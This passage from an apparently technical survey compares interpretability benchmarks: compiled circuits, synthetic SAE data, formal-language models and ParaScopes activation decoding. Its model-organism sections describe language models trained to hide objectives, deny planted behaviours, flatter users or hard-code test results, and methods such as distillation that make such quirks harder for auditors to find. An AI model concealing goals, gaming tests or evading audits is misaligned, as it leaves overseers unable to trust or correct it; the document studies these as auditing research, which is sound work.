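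Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. This is encouraging, but the reference explanations came from other researchers' analysis of the circuit.

Making more models with known circuits is still hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to apply SIIT to 30 further programs from TracrBench. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce its program on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining eight programs are probably easier to learn than the others, so a benchmark built this way may underrepresent complicated mechanisms.

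### Method rankings on ordinary models

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues similarly expect methods that fail on InterpBench to fail on large language models. If they are right, a poor score on a known circuit is enough to reject a method.

The best evidence on this comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, who ran the same methods on ordinary models and on an InterpBench-style model, all performing the IOI task. For the model with a known circuit, they calculated an AUROC over connections. Nobody knows the true connections in the ordinary models, so there they measured how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

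$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves exactly like the model scores 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
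|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, values from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Swapping each connection in turn, which measures exactly what EAP only estimates, was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random circuits on the model with the known circuit. A researcher who tested only on known circuits would have rejected it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its uneven results may be partly due to using fewer examples, because the method is so slow. The same researcher would have favored information flow routes, a method based on the similarity between one component's output and another's input. It did well on the known circuit but worse than random on the IOI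 task in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

For the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on these three models, the rank correlation of the known-circuit scores is about zero with the GPT-2 scores and about 0.65 with the Qwen scores. The scores from the two ordinary models correlate with each other at only about 0.47, so some of the disagreement does not come from artificial weights. Ten methods are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. EAP-IG on activations was at or near the top in all three models, so choosing a method by its known-circuit score could still have led to a good one.

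Method rankings can also differ between models with known circuits. Plain EAP was the weakest of the five methods in the InterpBench study, but it outscored one version of EAP-IG, 0.73 to 0.71, on the IOI model in *MIB*.

The two measures can also score the same circuit differently. In the hand-built model with two interchangeable inputs, ACDC's circuit reproduces the output perfectly on the test prompt even though it lacks a true connection, so it would get full marks for faithfulness but lose points on AUROC. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, found that combining several methods worked particularly well, but the competition also scored circuits by faithfulness. Calculating CMD for the models with known circuits would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the models.

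## Planted features and planted behaviours

Compiling a program into a transformer fixes the model's whole mechanism, but the resulting weights are unnaturally tidy. Researchers can also plant something smaller, either by generating vectors from known directions and testing whether an SAE finds those directions, or by training a language model to behave unusually and testing whether an auditor discovers the behaviour.

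### Vectors built from known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 planted features. No language model takes part. Each planted feature has a direction $d_i$, which is a random vector of length 1, and a probability $p_i$ of being active. To make one activation $a$, they draw a list $g$ of correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each feature, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold:

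$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau_i$ depends on $p_i$. A feature that should be active 5% of the time switches on when its number exceeds about 1.64. The correlations in $\Sigma$ make some features tend to occur together, as "coffee" and "morning" might in real text. Each active feature then gets a random strength, and the activation is the sum

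$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} z_i\,\text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)\, d_i + b,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ set the feature's typical strength and its spread, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $b$ is a fixed offset.

About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Siblings exclude each other, so "dog" and "bird" are never active at once. The most common feature has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest has a probability of 0.0005. On average, 34 features are active at once.

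With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, overlap is unavoidable. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in the activations of Gemma-2-2B.

Because they know every direction and every moment at which it was active, they can score an SAE in ways that are impossible on a real model. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different planted direction $d_i$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the result over the $L$ pairs:

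$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

The F1 score measures how well an SAE feature's activity matches a planted feature's. It combines precision (how often the planted feature is active when the SAE feature is) with recall (how often the SAE feature is active when the planted one is). A perfect score is 1.

These scores can settle whether "animal" is part of "cat" or a separate feature, which decoding did not settle in the four-number example. In SynthSAEBench, a parent feature and its child have separate directions, so an SAE that merges them is wrong.

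### How much the SAEs find

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 features each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88. Nested parts of their dictionary each learn to reconstruct the input on their own, so the first features tend to learn the most general concepts. Linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common planted features averaged 0.974, so the SAEs missed some information that a weighted sum could recover.

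The SAEs did learn a great deal. In Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 35 SAEs trained on the same data had MCC scores from 0.56 to 0.79, while a random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest planted direction.

These data satisfy the assumption behind SAEs that an activation is a sum of a few directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failures come from how SAEs are designed and trained. The SAEs' size may also explain some of the failures, since 4,096 features cannot represent 16,384, and an SAE with too few features reduces its error by blending several planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat it as part of the problem to solve, because SAEs for real models are probably too small as well.

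Korznikov and colleagues removed the mismatch. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, gave each SAE 3,200 features, and set the number active at once to the true average of 20. They counted a planted feature as found if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, found 99.9%. Recovery was therefore possible even with 32 features per dimension, but good reconstruction didn't show which SAEs had achieved it.

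When some planted features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK found 43% of them and the other three designs found 7–9%, nearly all among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

TopK's success also depends on choosing the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 planted features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it kept active rose from 20 to 50.

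Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare. The percentage that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite uses a similarity cut-off of 0.9 rather than 0.8, and MCC has no cut-off. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even on the same data, the match between directions and the match between activities can peak at different numbers of active features. Allowing more active features helps an SAE catch the occurrences of a planted feature but also causes more false alarms.

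### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but scored poorly on both feature directions and feature activity. An ordinary SAE calculates all its feature activities in one step. Matching Pursuit instead picks the feature whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

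This procedure can list an inactive feature as active if the feature's direction happens to overlap with the remainder. Suppose the remainder after several steps has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction of an inactive feature. Using that feature removes $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the remaining squared error, so the reconstruction improves even though the feature is false.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by varying the vector length from 256 to 1,536 numbers while keeping the number of planted features fixed. Shorter vectors force the directions to overlap more. As overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but its MCC and F1 scores fell. This is strong evidence that Matching Pursuit was fitting the overlap. Nobody could run the same experiment on a language model, because its overlap can't be adjusted.

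Synthetic results matter for real models only if SAEs behave similarly on both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to five effects that researchers had already seen in language models and that also appear in their data:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.
- SAE features are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
- More active features bring higher recall and lower precision.
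- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well.

The broad pattern also held when the correlations, the activity rates and the depth of the trees changed. It was less stable when the strength of each feature varied widely, where the standard SAE, which uses a simple penalty on total activity, had the best MCC.

This is a reasonable case for using the benchmark to reject bad designs, but weaker support for any particular figure, because the number of features in a real model, their correlations and the depth of their hierarchy are all guesses. Some concepts may also not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and recommend the benchmark as a complement to tests on real models.

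### Checking the scores used on real models

Planted features can also show whether the usual scores for SAEs measure what they should. Chanin built synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, and compared the results with the SAEs' MCC and F1 scores. He included a perfect SAE, with directions and activities copied from the planted features.

Spurious correlation removal failed this check. On real models, the test starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of 10, its scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with MCC, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

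A second test, targeted probe perturbation, barely correlated with MCC at its standard setting. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features, had correlations with MCC of up to 0.87. But on the simplest task, nearly all the SAEs had a probing accuracy above 99%, although their MCC scores differed widely.

Chanin could not check automated labels because the planted features have no meaning in words. Feature 1,347, for example, is active in some vectors, but those vectors have no text for a labelling model to use. Sentence embeddings do come with known text, but their true directions are unknown.

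### Models trained on formal languages

Planted directions are also limited because no later computation uses them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from known grammars, so they had models to intervene on. The languages were matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. Each transformer had two layers and produced valid text more than 99% of the time.

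The grammar determines which quantities matter. For instance, an arithmetic expression needs exactly one more expression after "plus 3" to be complete. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. In the English model, they found features for each part of speech, including one that was active only on adjectives.

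They then fixed these features at values from strongly negative to strongly positive and let the model continue the input. If the model relied on the arithmetic feature to decide when to stop, a high value should have made it stop after one expression. In their four examples, the input needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many whatever the feature's value. Fixing the adjective feature also had essentially no effect on the generated sentences.

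An SAE feature can match a quantity in the grammar very closely and still have no visible effect on the output. A feature's activity alone is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature. The model may still use the quantity, however. The bracket and arithmetic models must keep some kind of count to write valid text, and other features may carry that count too. If they do, changing one feature would make no difference, just as removing one of two interchangeable inputs made none in the model that misled ACDC.

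The results also depended heavily on details of training. One measure was how often the model's output was still valid when its activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. For TopK SAEs on the English grammar, the average was 92.5% without normalisation and 0.4% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised.

To get features that do affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the feature activities for two tokens in the same sentence, and let $g$ stand for the SAE's decoder followed by the rest of the model. The new term is the squared difference between

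$$g\left(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of two sets of feature activities should thus produce the same blend of the two outputs. With this term, fixing the adjective feature changed the mix of words in the expected way, although the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the mix had clearly shifted.

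The remedy is also biased towards features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In the English model it found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words are the same wherever they appear. It missed nouns, whose possible next words depend on whether they are subjects or objects, and it found no features in the bracket and arithmetic models. A feature that controls the output may also differ from what the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway.

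### Models trained to hide something

The grammars define the task but not how the transformer performs it. This gap is much larger in a model organism, a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some hidden behaviour or piece of knowledge. The researchers know the training data and can measure the behaviour, but gradient descent set the weights, and the behaviour may depend on one direction, on hundreds, or on different ones in different contexts. They can therefore check an auditor's report that the model flatters its users, but they have no known mechanism against which to check a claim that a particular SAE feature represents flattery.

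The best-known example is the hidden-objective model of Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Its objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and further training taught it to conceal this. Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active SAE features was one of several techniques in the audit. Because the teams could combine techniques, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Researchers have since audited the model again with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text.

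An audit with human teams is also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one.

### AuditBench

Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need the right context.

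Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained each one further to deny its behaviour. They trained half to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises examples of confessions. The KTO models confessed less often.

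The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0 |
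| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Forcing the start of an answer, many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques, agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. For instance, when models that favour Anthropic's researchers were made to write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

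Tools that use activations helped on some models. The five tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer would predict. On models trained on documents and then on imitation, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

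SAEs did help in one case, with one of the models that were biased against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs when it used SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that only generate prompts.

A tool can score low in AuditBench even if its output is correct. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might narrow the gap, so the ranking of tools may already be out of date.

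The agent can also succeed when the tool misreads the activations. It may find the behaviour by chatting with the model, or a wrong label may prompt a question that happens to reveal it. AuditBench measures whether a tool helps someone discover a behaviour, which is what an auditor needs, but it tests claims about individual latents only indirectly.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that model organisms give interpretability methods an unfair advantage. Training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. They ran each model before and after this training on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

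$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right]$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the middle layer. They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into likely words and also used it to steer the model. When steered this way and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

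Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it send the models five prompts. It identified the general aim of the training in 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the activation differences identified it in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The trace remained visible when they compared the trained model with a version from before its chat training, so the narrow topic stood out more than the effects of chat training. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace.

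Their explanation is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more probable in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with its value from before training. The models got worse at predicting their training data, as expected. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the bias towards the topic had made those predictions worse. The third had changed too much overall for a clear result.

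The objection therefore has good support, at least for methods that compare a model with its earlier version. Such a method can identify the topic of the training from a constant shift in the activations without revealing how the model produces the behaviour. An undesired habit that emerged during broad training might leave no such shift.

### Making the traces harder to read

The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that one unrelated example for every ten on the topic weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, their agents no longer identified the training aim reliably. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially a Llama model. Training on fewer examples involved the same trade-off, and removing the concept from the activations during training helped only a little.

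Szablewski and colleagues tested the remedy more strictly. A model that shows a behaviour less often is harder to audit, so they adjusted the training until the different versions of each model organism showed it about equally often. They used three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

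When the strength of the behaviour was held roughly constant, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. With the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had also used, models trained on mixed data tended to be somewhat harder to read, but many of the scores were no better than noise. Some of the benefit of mixing in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from weakening the behaviour rather than hiding it better.

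Two other remedies worked better. The first built the quirk into a normal stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These quirks were usually harder to detect with activation oracles and steering than quirks added afterwards. The second was distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the outputs of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for the fresh models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model avoids the unnatural style of the original training data because it is trained only on ordinary-looking answers.

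AuditBench finds that models trained on documents are easier to audit than those trained on conversations, but this could be partly because their behaviours are stronger, since it does not match the strength of behaviours across training methods. Half of the conversation training data was also ordinary chat, which may have made the models trained on it harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models unusually easy to audit, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways.

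Harder model organisms are useful for comparing auditing tools, but nobody knows which of them resemble a model with a naturally acquired fault. They also make the tools' failures more difficult to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues applied activation oracles to activations from prompts that didn't trigger the quirk. A model with a fixation on submarines may not represent submarines while it answers a question about gardening. An oracle whose output doesn't mention submarines then fails the audit, even though it may have described that activation correctly.

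## Translating a language model's activations into SONAR

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's activations contain, so *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the text that the model wrote next, which is known. It takes the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta language model, at the end of a paragraph and tries to recover the following paragraph from them. One of its two methods translates the activations into a SONAR vector, which SONAR's decoder then turns into text.

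They wanted to find out whether language models plan ahead. They say a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations before the model writes it.

### From a paragraph break to the next paragraph

A larger model turned passages from the web into a million writing prompts, each with a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama's responses contain about 10 million paragraphs. Each paragraph ends with a double line break, and the activations come from the token containing that break. At that point Llama has processed all the text so far but has written none of the next paragraph.

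The first method is a linear map. Its input, $r$, is everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers add to the residual stream at the break, with each number rescaled. Its output is a prediction of $s$, the SONAR vector of the next paragraph:

$$\hat{s} = Wr + b$$

Pochinkov and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ on 100,000 samples to minimise the squared distance between $\hat{s}$ and $s$. This loss rewards predicting an average of the possible continuations, as it does in the simplest Large Concept Model.

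An earlier blog post about the project, also called *ParaScopes*, reports that the map had a loss of 0.784 on held-out text. If the rescaled SONAR vectors had a variance of 1 in each dimension, as the post's description suggests, always guessing the mean would give a loss of 1, and the map would explain only about 22% of the variance. A network with two hidden layers had a slightly lower loss of 0.758.

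The second method, which needs neither training nor SONAR, builds on an experiment in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* by Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues. Llama gets a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and a double line break. The researchers replace the activations at this break with the saved ones and let Llama write up to 128 tokens. Anything it writes about the original document must come from the transplanted activations.

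### Baselines and results

The lowest baseline is the text Llama generates from the nearly empty prompt without a transplant. Other baselines add the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph to that prompt. For an upper baseline, Llama regenerates the paragraph from the full original text. The result still differs from the real paragraph because Llama samples its words at random. Encoding the real paragraph with SONAR and decoding it again measures how much SONAR itself loses.

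Pochinkov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the recovered and real paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini grade how well their subjects and details matched. In the table, "related subject" means the paragraphs are from at least adjacent fields, such as history and archaeology, and "moderate detail" means they share details with some supporting facts. The 55% for five revealed tokens comes from the blog post.

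| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject (%) | Moderate detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty prompt | 0.20 | 4 | – |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| Five tokens revealed | 0.50 | 55 | 17 |
| Written again from the full text | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |
| SONAR round trip | 0.94 | – | – |

The linear map usually preserved the subject but lost the details, and its text was clumsy. According to the blog post, GPT-4o-mini judged 1.9% of the map's paragraphs mostly coherent, compared with 53.0% of the transplant's. For a paragraph about migraine triggers, the map produced repetitive advice on managing migraine, while the transplant produced fluent advice about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the map described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a template with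 blanks for the year, place and field.

Pochinkov and colleagues describe the recovered information as equivalent to five or more tokens of future text, but that number depends heavily on the measure. On subject, the map did better than even ten revealed tokens, which scored 51%, but on moderate detail it fell far short of five. The first few tokens of a paragraph may also reveal little about its subject. One real paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", and the transplant produced "In conclusion, the concept of" followed by "nothingness". An activation that carried little more than the first word could have led to this text, with Llama filling in a stock phrase and a topic to go with it. A score level with five revealed tokens therefore doesn't mean that Llama's next five tokens are already fixed.

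### Reading a plan or inferring a topic

Llama computes its activations from the text so far, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the next paragraph than that text does. Writing the paragraph again with only the text and the model scored much higher than either method. The writing prompt also includes the document's title and topics. A map that had learned only to detect that a document is about migraine would match the subject of many paragraphs without extracting any plan for the next one. SONAR's decoder, which produces sentences even from vague vectors, could then supply the details.

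Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might use correlations to infer plans that aren't there. Their map is linear, but a linear map may be enough to carry a topic from one space to another, and under their definition such a map would still count as evidence of planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* similarly concludes that a model plans its response if a probe can predict properties of that response with non-trivial accuracy. The blog post more cautiously calls the evidence for explicit planning weak and finds stronger support for "implicit steering", in which a model follows learned patterns from one step to the next without representing where the text will end up.

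One control, the nearly empty prompt, shows that generic paragraphs would not score as well. The transplant has no trained map, so correlations learned by a map can't explain its results. But both methods' results could still reflect only the document's general topic. A stricter test would check whether the predicted vector is closer to the next paragraph than to other paragraphs of the same document, which share its topic.

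The most important missing control is a predictor that is given the earlier text but not the activations. An informal experiment came close to this by training small Large Concept Models on documents written by the same Llama model. Given only the SONAR vector of the prompt, one of them predicted the paragraphs with an average cosine similarity of 0.53. This isn't directly comparable with the linear map's 0.55, because the experiment also averaged over later paragraphs and may have measured similarity differently. Still, it suggests that much of the map's score could come from the prompt's topic.

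*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim et al., 2026) included such a control in a study of stories. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. A language model marked the main events and labeled whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes predicted these labels for later events from the activations at the end of each event. Other linear probes made the same predictions from text embeddings of the story so far.

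The activation probes did better than guessing from the labels' overall frequency for at least the next four events, but they clearly outperformed the text probes only for the next event. Their advantage there was 0.041 to 0.090 in average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. Without the text probes, the experiment would have seemed to show that activations reveal a plan several events long. The advantage for the next event is better evidence that something about the future is easier to read from activations than from text, although a stronger text predictor might reduce that advantage.

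A similar comparison is possible for answer length, which Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted from the activations at the end of the prompt in *How Much is Left?*. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the average error was 58.7 tokens when always guessing the median, 42.3 for a linear probe, and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary. Simple features of the text therefore accounted for half of the probe's gain over the median. Probes trained on shuffled lengths did far worse, which shows that the probe needs the true pairing of activations and answers, but a probe that infers the likely length from the topic would also pass this control. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the estimate.

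### Can the model use it, and does it?

The transplant provides some evidence about whether Llama uses the activations, because Llama itself turns them into text. It shows that Llama can use them when it has no other context. In ordinary writing, every later token can also attend to the prompt and the earlier paragraphs, so Llama may not need the information in the paragraph break's activations.

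According to the blog post, the researchers tested which layers matter in a transplant, using a single pair of topics. They prompted Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They then combined the lower layers' activations from one version with the upper layers' activations from the other and checked which topic the model wrote about. The first 25 layers made little difference, and layers 25 to 35 made the most. The final layer had a smaller effect, probably because it directly determines the first word. This suggests where the transplant gets its information, but the test used the nearly empty prompt, so it can't show what Gemma uses in ordinary writing.

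Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use such information in ordinary writing by having them complete rhyming couplets. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes could predict the coming rhyme well from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only 2% of the completions took on the other rhyme. When they replaced the activations at the last word of the first line instead, 75% did. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the size used in *ParaScopes*, the figures were 0% and 87%. Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where the swap changed 67% of the rhymes.

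Paragraphs may work differently from rhymes, since a rhyme depends on one earlier word. The same experiment could be run on a document by replacing the activations at a paragraph break, leaving the rest of the text in place, and checking whether the topic of the next paragraph changes. Pochinkov and colleagues did not do this, and they leave open how far the signals they found affect what the model writes. Steering results for stories are mixed. Jung and colleagues pushed activations along a probe's direction for changes in relationships. In one model, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but they found no comparable control in another model whose events were just as easy to predict.

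### When the decoding fails

Results were weaker for whole documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama summarised each document in a few bullet points, and the researchers trained a second linear map to predict the SONAR vector of this outline from the activations at the end of the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of decoded outlines shared even minimal detail with the original, compared with 57% of decoded paragraphs. An outline about student loans became a list of school expenses that kept repeating "Increased Expenditure". One about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became a list about small dinosaurs.

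Pochinkov and colleagues infer that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't store the plan in a linearly readable form. A third possibility is that SONAR is a poor target for outlines. Barrault and colleagues found that SONAR reconstructs text less well beyond 250 characters, and most of the published examples are longer than that. *ParaScopes* compares the decoded outlines with ones that another model wrote from the full text, but it gives no scores for how well SONAR reconstructs the outlines. The squared-distance loss may also have produced averages that don't correspond to any outline.

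It helps to test the target space first. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) decodes speech from brain recordings through a text embedding. It chooses the embedding space partly by how well encoding and then decoding preserves sentences, and by whether slightly wrong vectors still decode to a similar meaning. For ParaScopes, the second test would use the trained map's errors, since random noise is too mild a test.

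Another negative result concerns timing. For 20 pairs of topics, the researchers asked Gemma-2-9B for a paragraph on the first topic and then one on the second, and applied the transplant to tokens near the break. The average similarity of the output to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches the break. (The last figure isn't a prediction in the same sense, because the second paragraph has already begun.)

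An activation before the break can score low and still contain information about the second topic. The prompt names that topic, and by the injectivity theorem an activation almost surely determines the whole prompt. A transplant from the middle of a sentence is likely to make the model finish that sentence, whatever else the activation contains. When the researchers replaced a token five places before the real break with an early break, the similarity at that position was 0.45, compared with the usual 0.12. Gemma could therefore retrieve the second topic as soon as a break appeared, perhaps by attending to the prompt. This is consistent with Gemma preparing each paragraph at the last moment, but it also shows that a failed decoding at one token is weak evidence about what information the model has available.

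### Training activations to be decodable

The blog post suggests improving the linear map by training it on the decoded words instead of the distance between vectors. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, did something similar with a different embedding space. They add ten special tokens to a user's query and train these tokens, along with small networks that process their activations, while the language model stays frozen. The loss is

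$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 - \sum_j \log P\left(r_j \mid p_1, \ldots, p_{10}, r_{<j}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the model's own response to the query and $e$ is its embedding. The predicted embedding, $\hat{e}$, and the ten vectors $p_1, \ldots, p_{10}$ come from the activations at the special tokens. The first term pushes $\hat{e}$ toward $e$, and the second requires the frozen model to write $r$ from the ten vectors alone.

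A language model judged more than 81% of the decoded texts to be valid continuations of the query when both terms were used, but almost none when the second was removed. Without the second term, the embeddings still scored 67.5 on a set of standard tasks, compared with 67.9 with both. An embedding can thus be useful for search and classification even when it isn't in a format the decoder can turn into sensible text.

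The 81% doesn't show that a response already existed in the model's activations before the special tokens were added. Training shaped those tokens to prepare a response, and they give the model ten extra positions at which to do so. A valid continuation also needn't match what the model would have written. A capable language model could write a sensible answer from vectors that carried only the query's topic. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in tests of models that answer questions about activations, where a model given only the input text did about as well.

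## Latent reasoning models and their known solution steps

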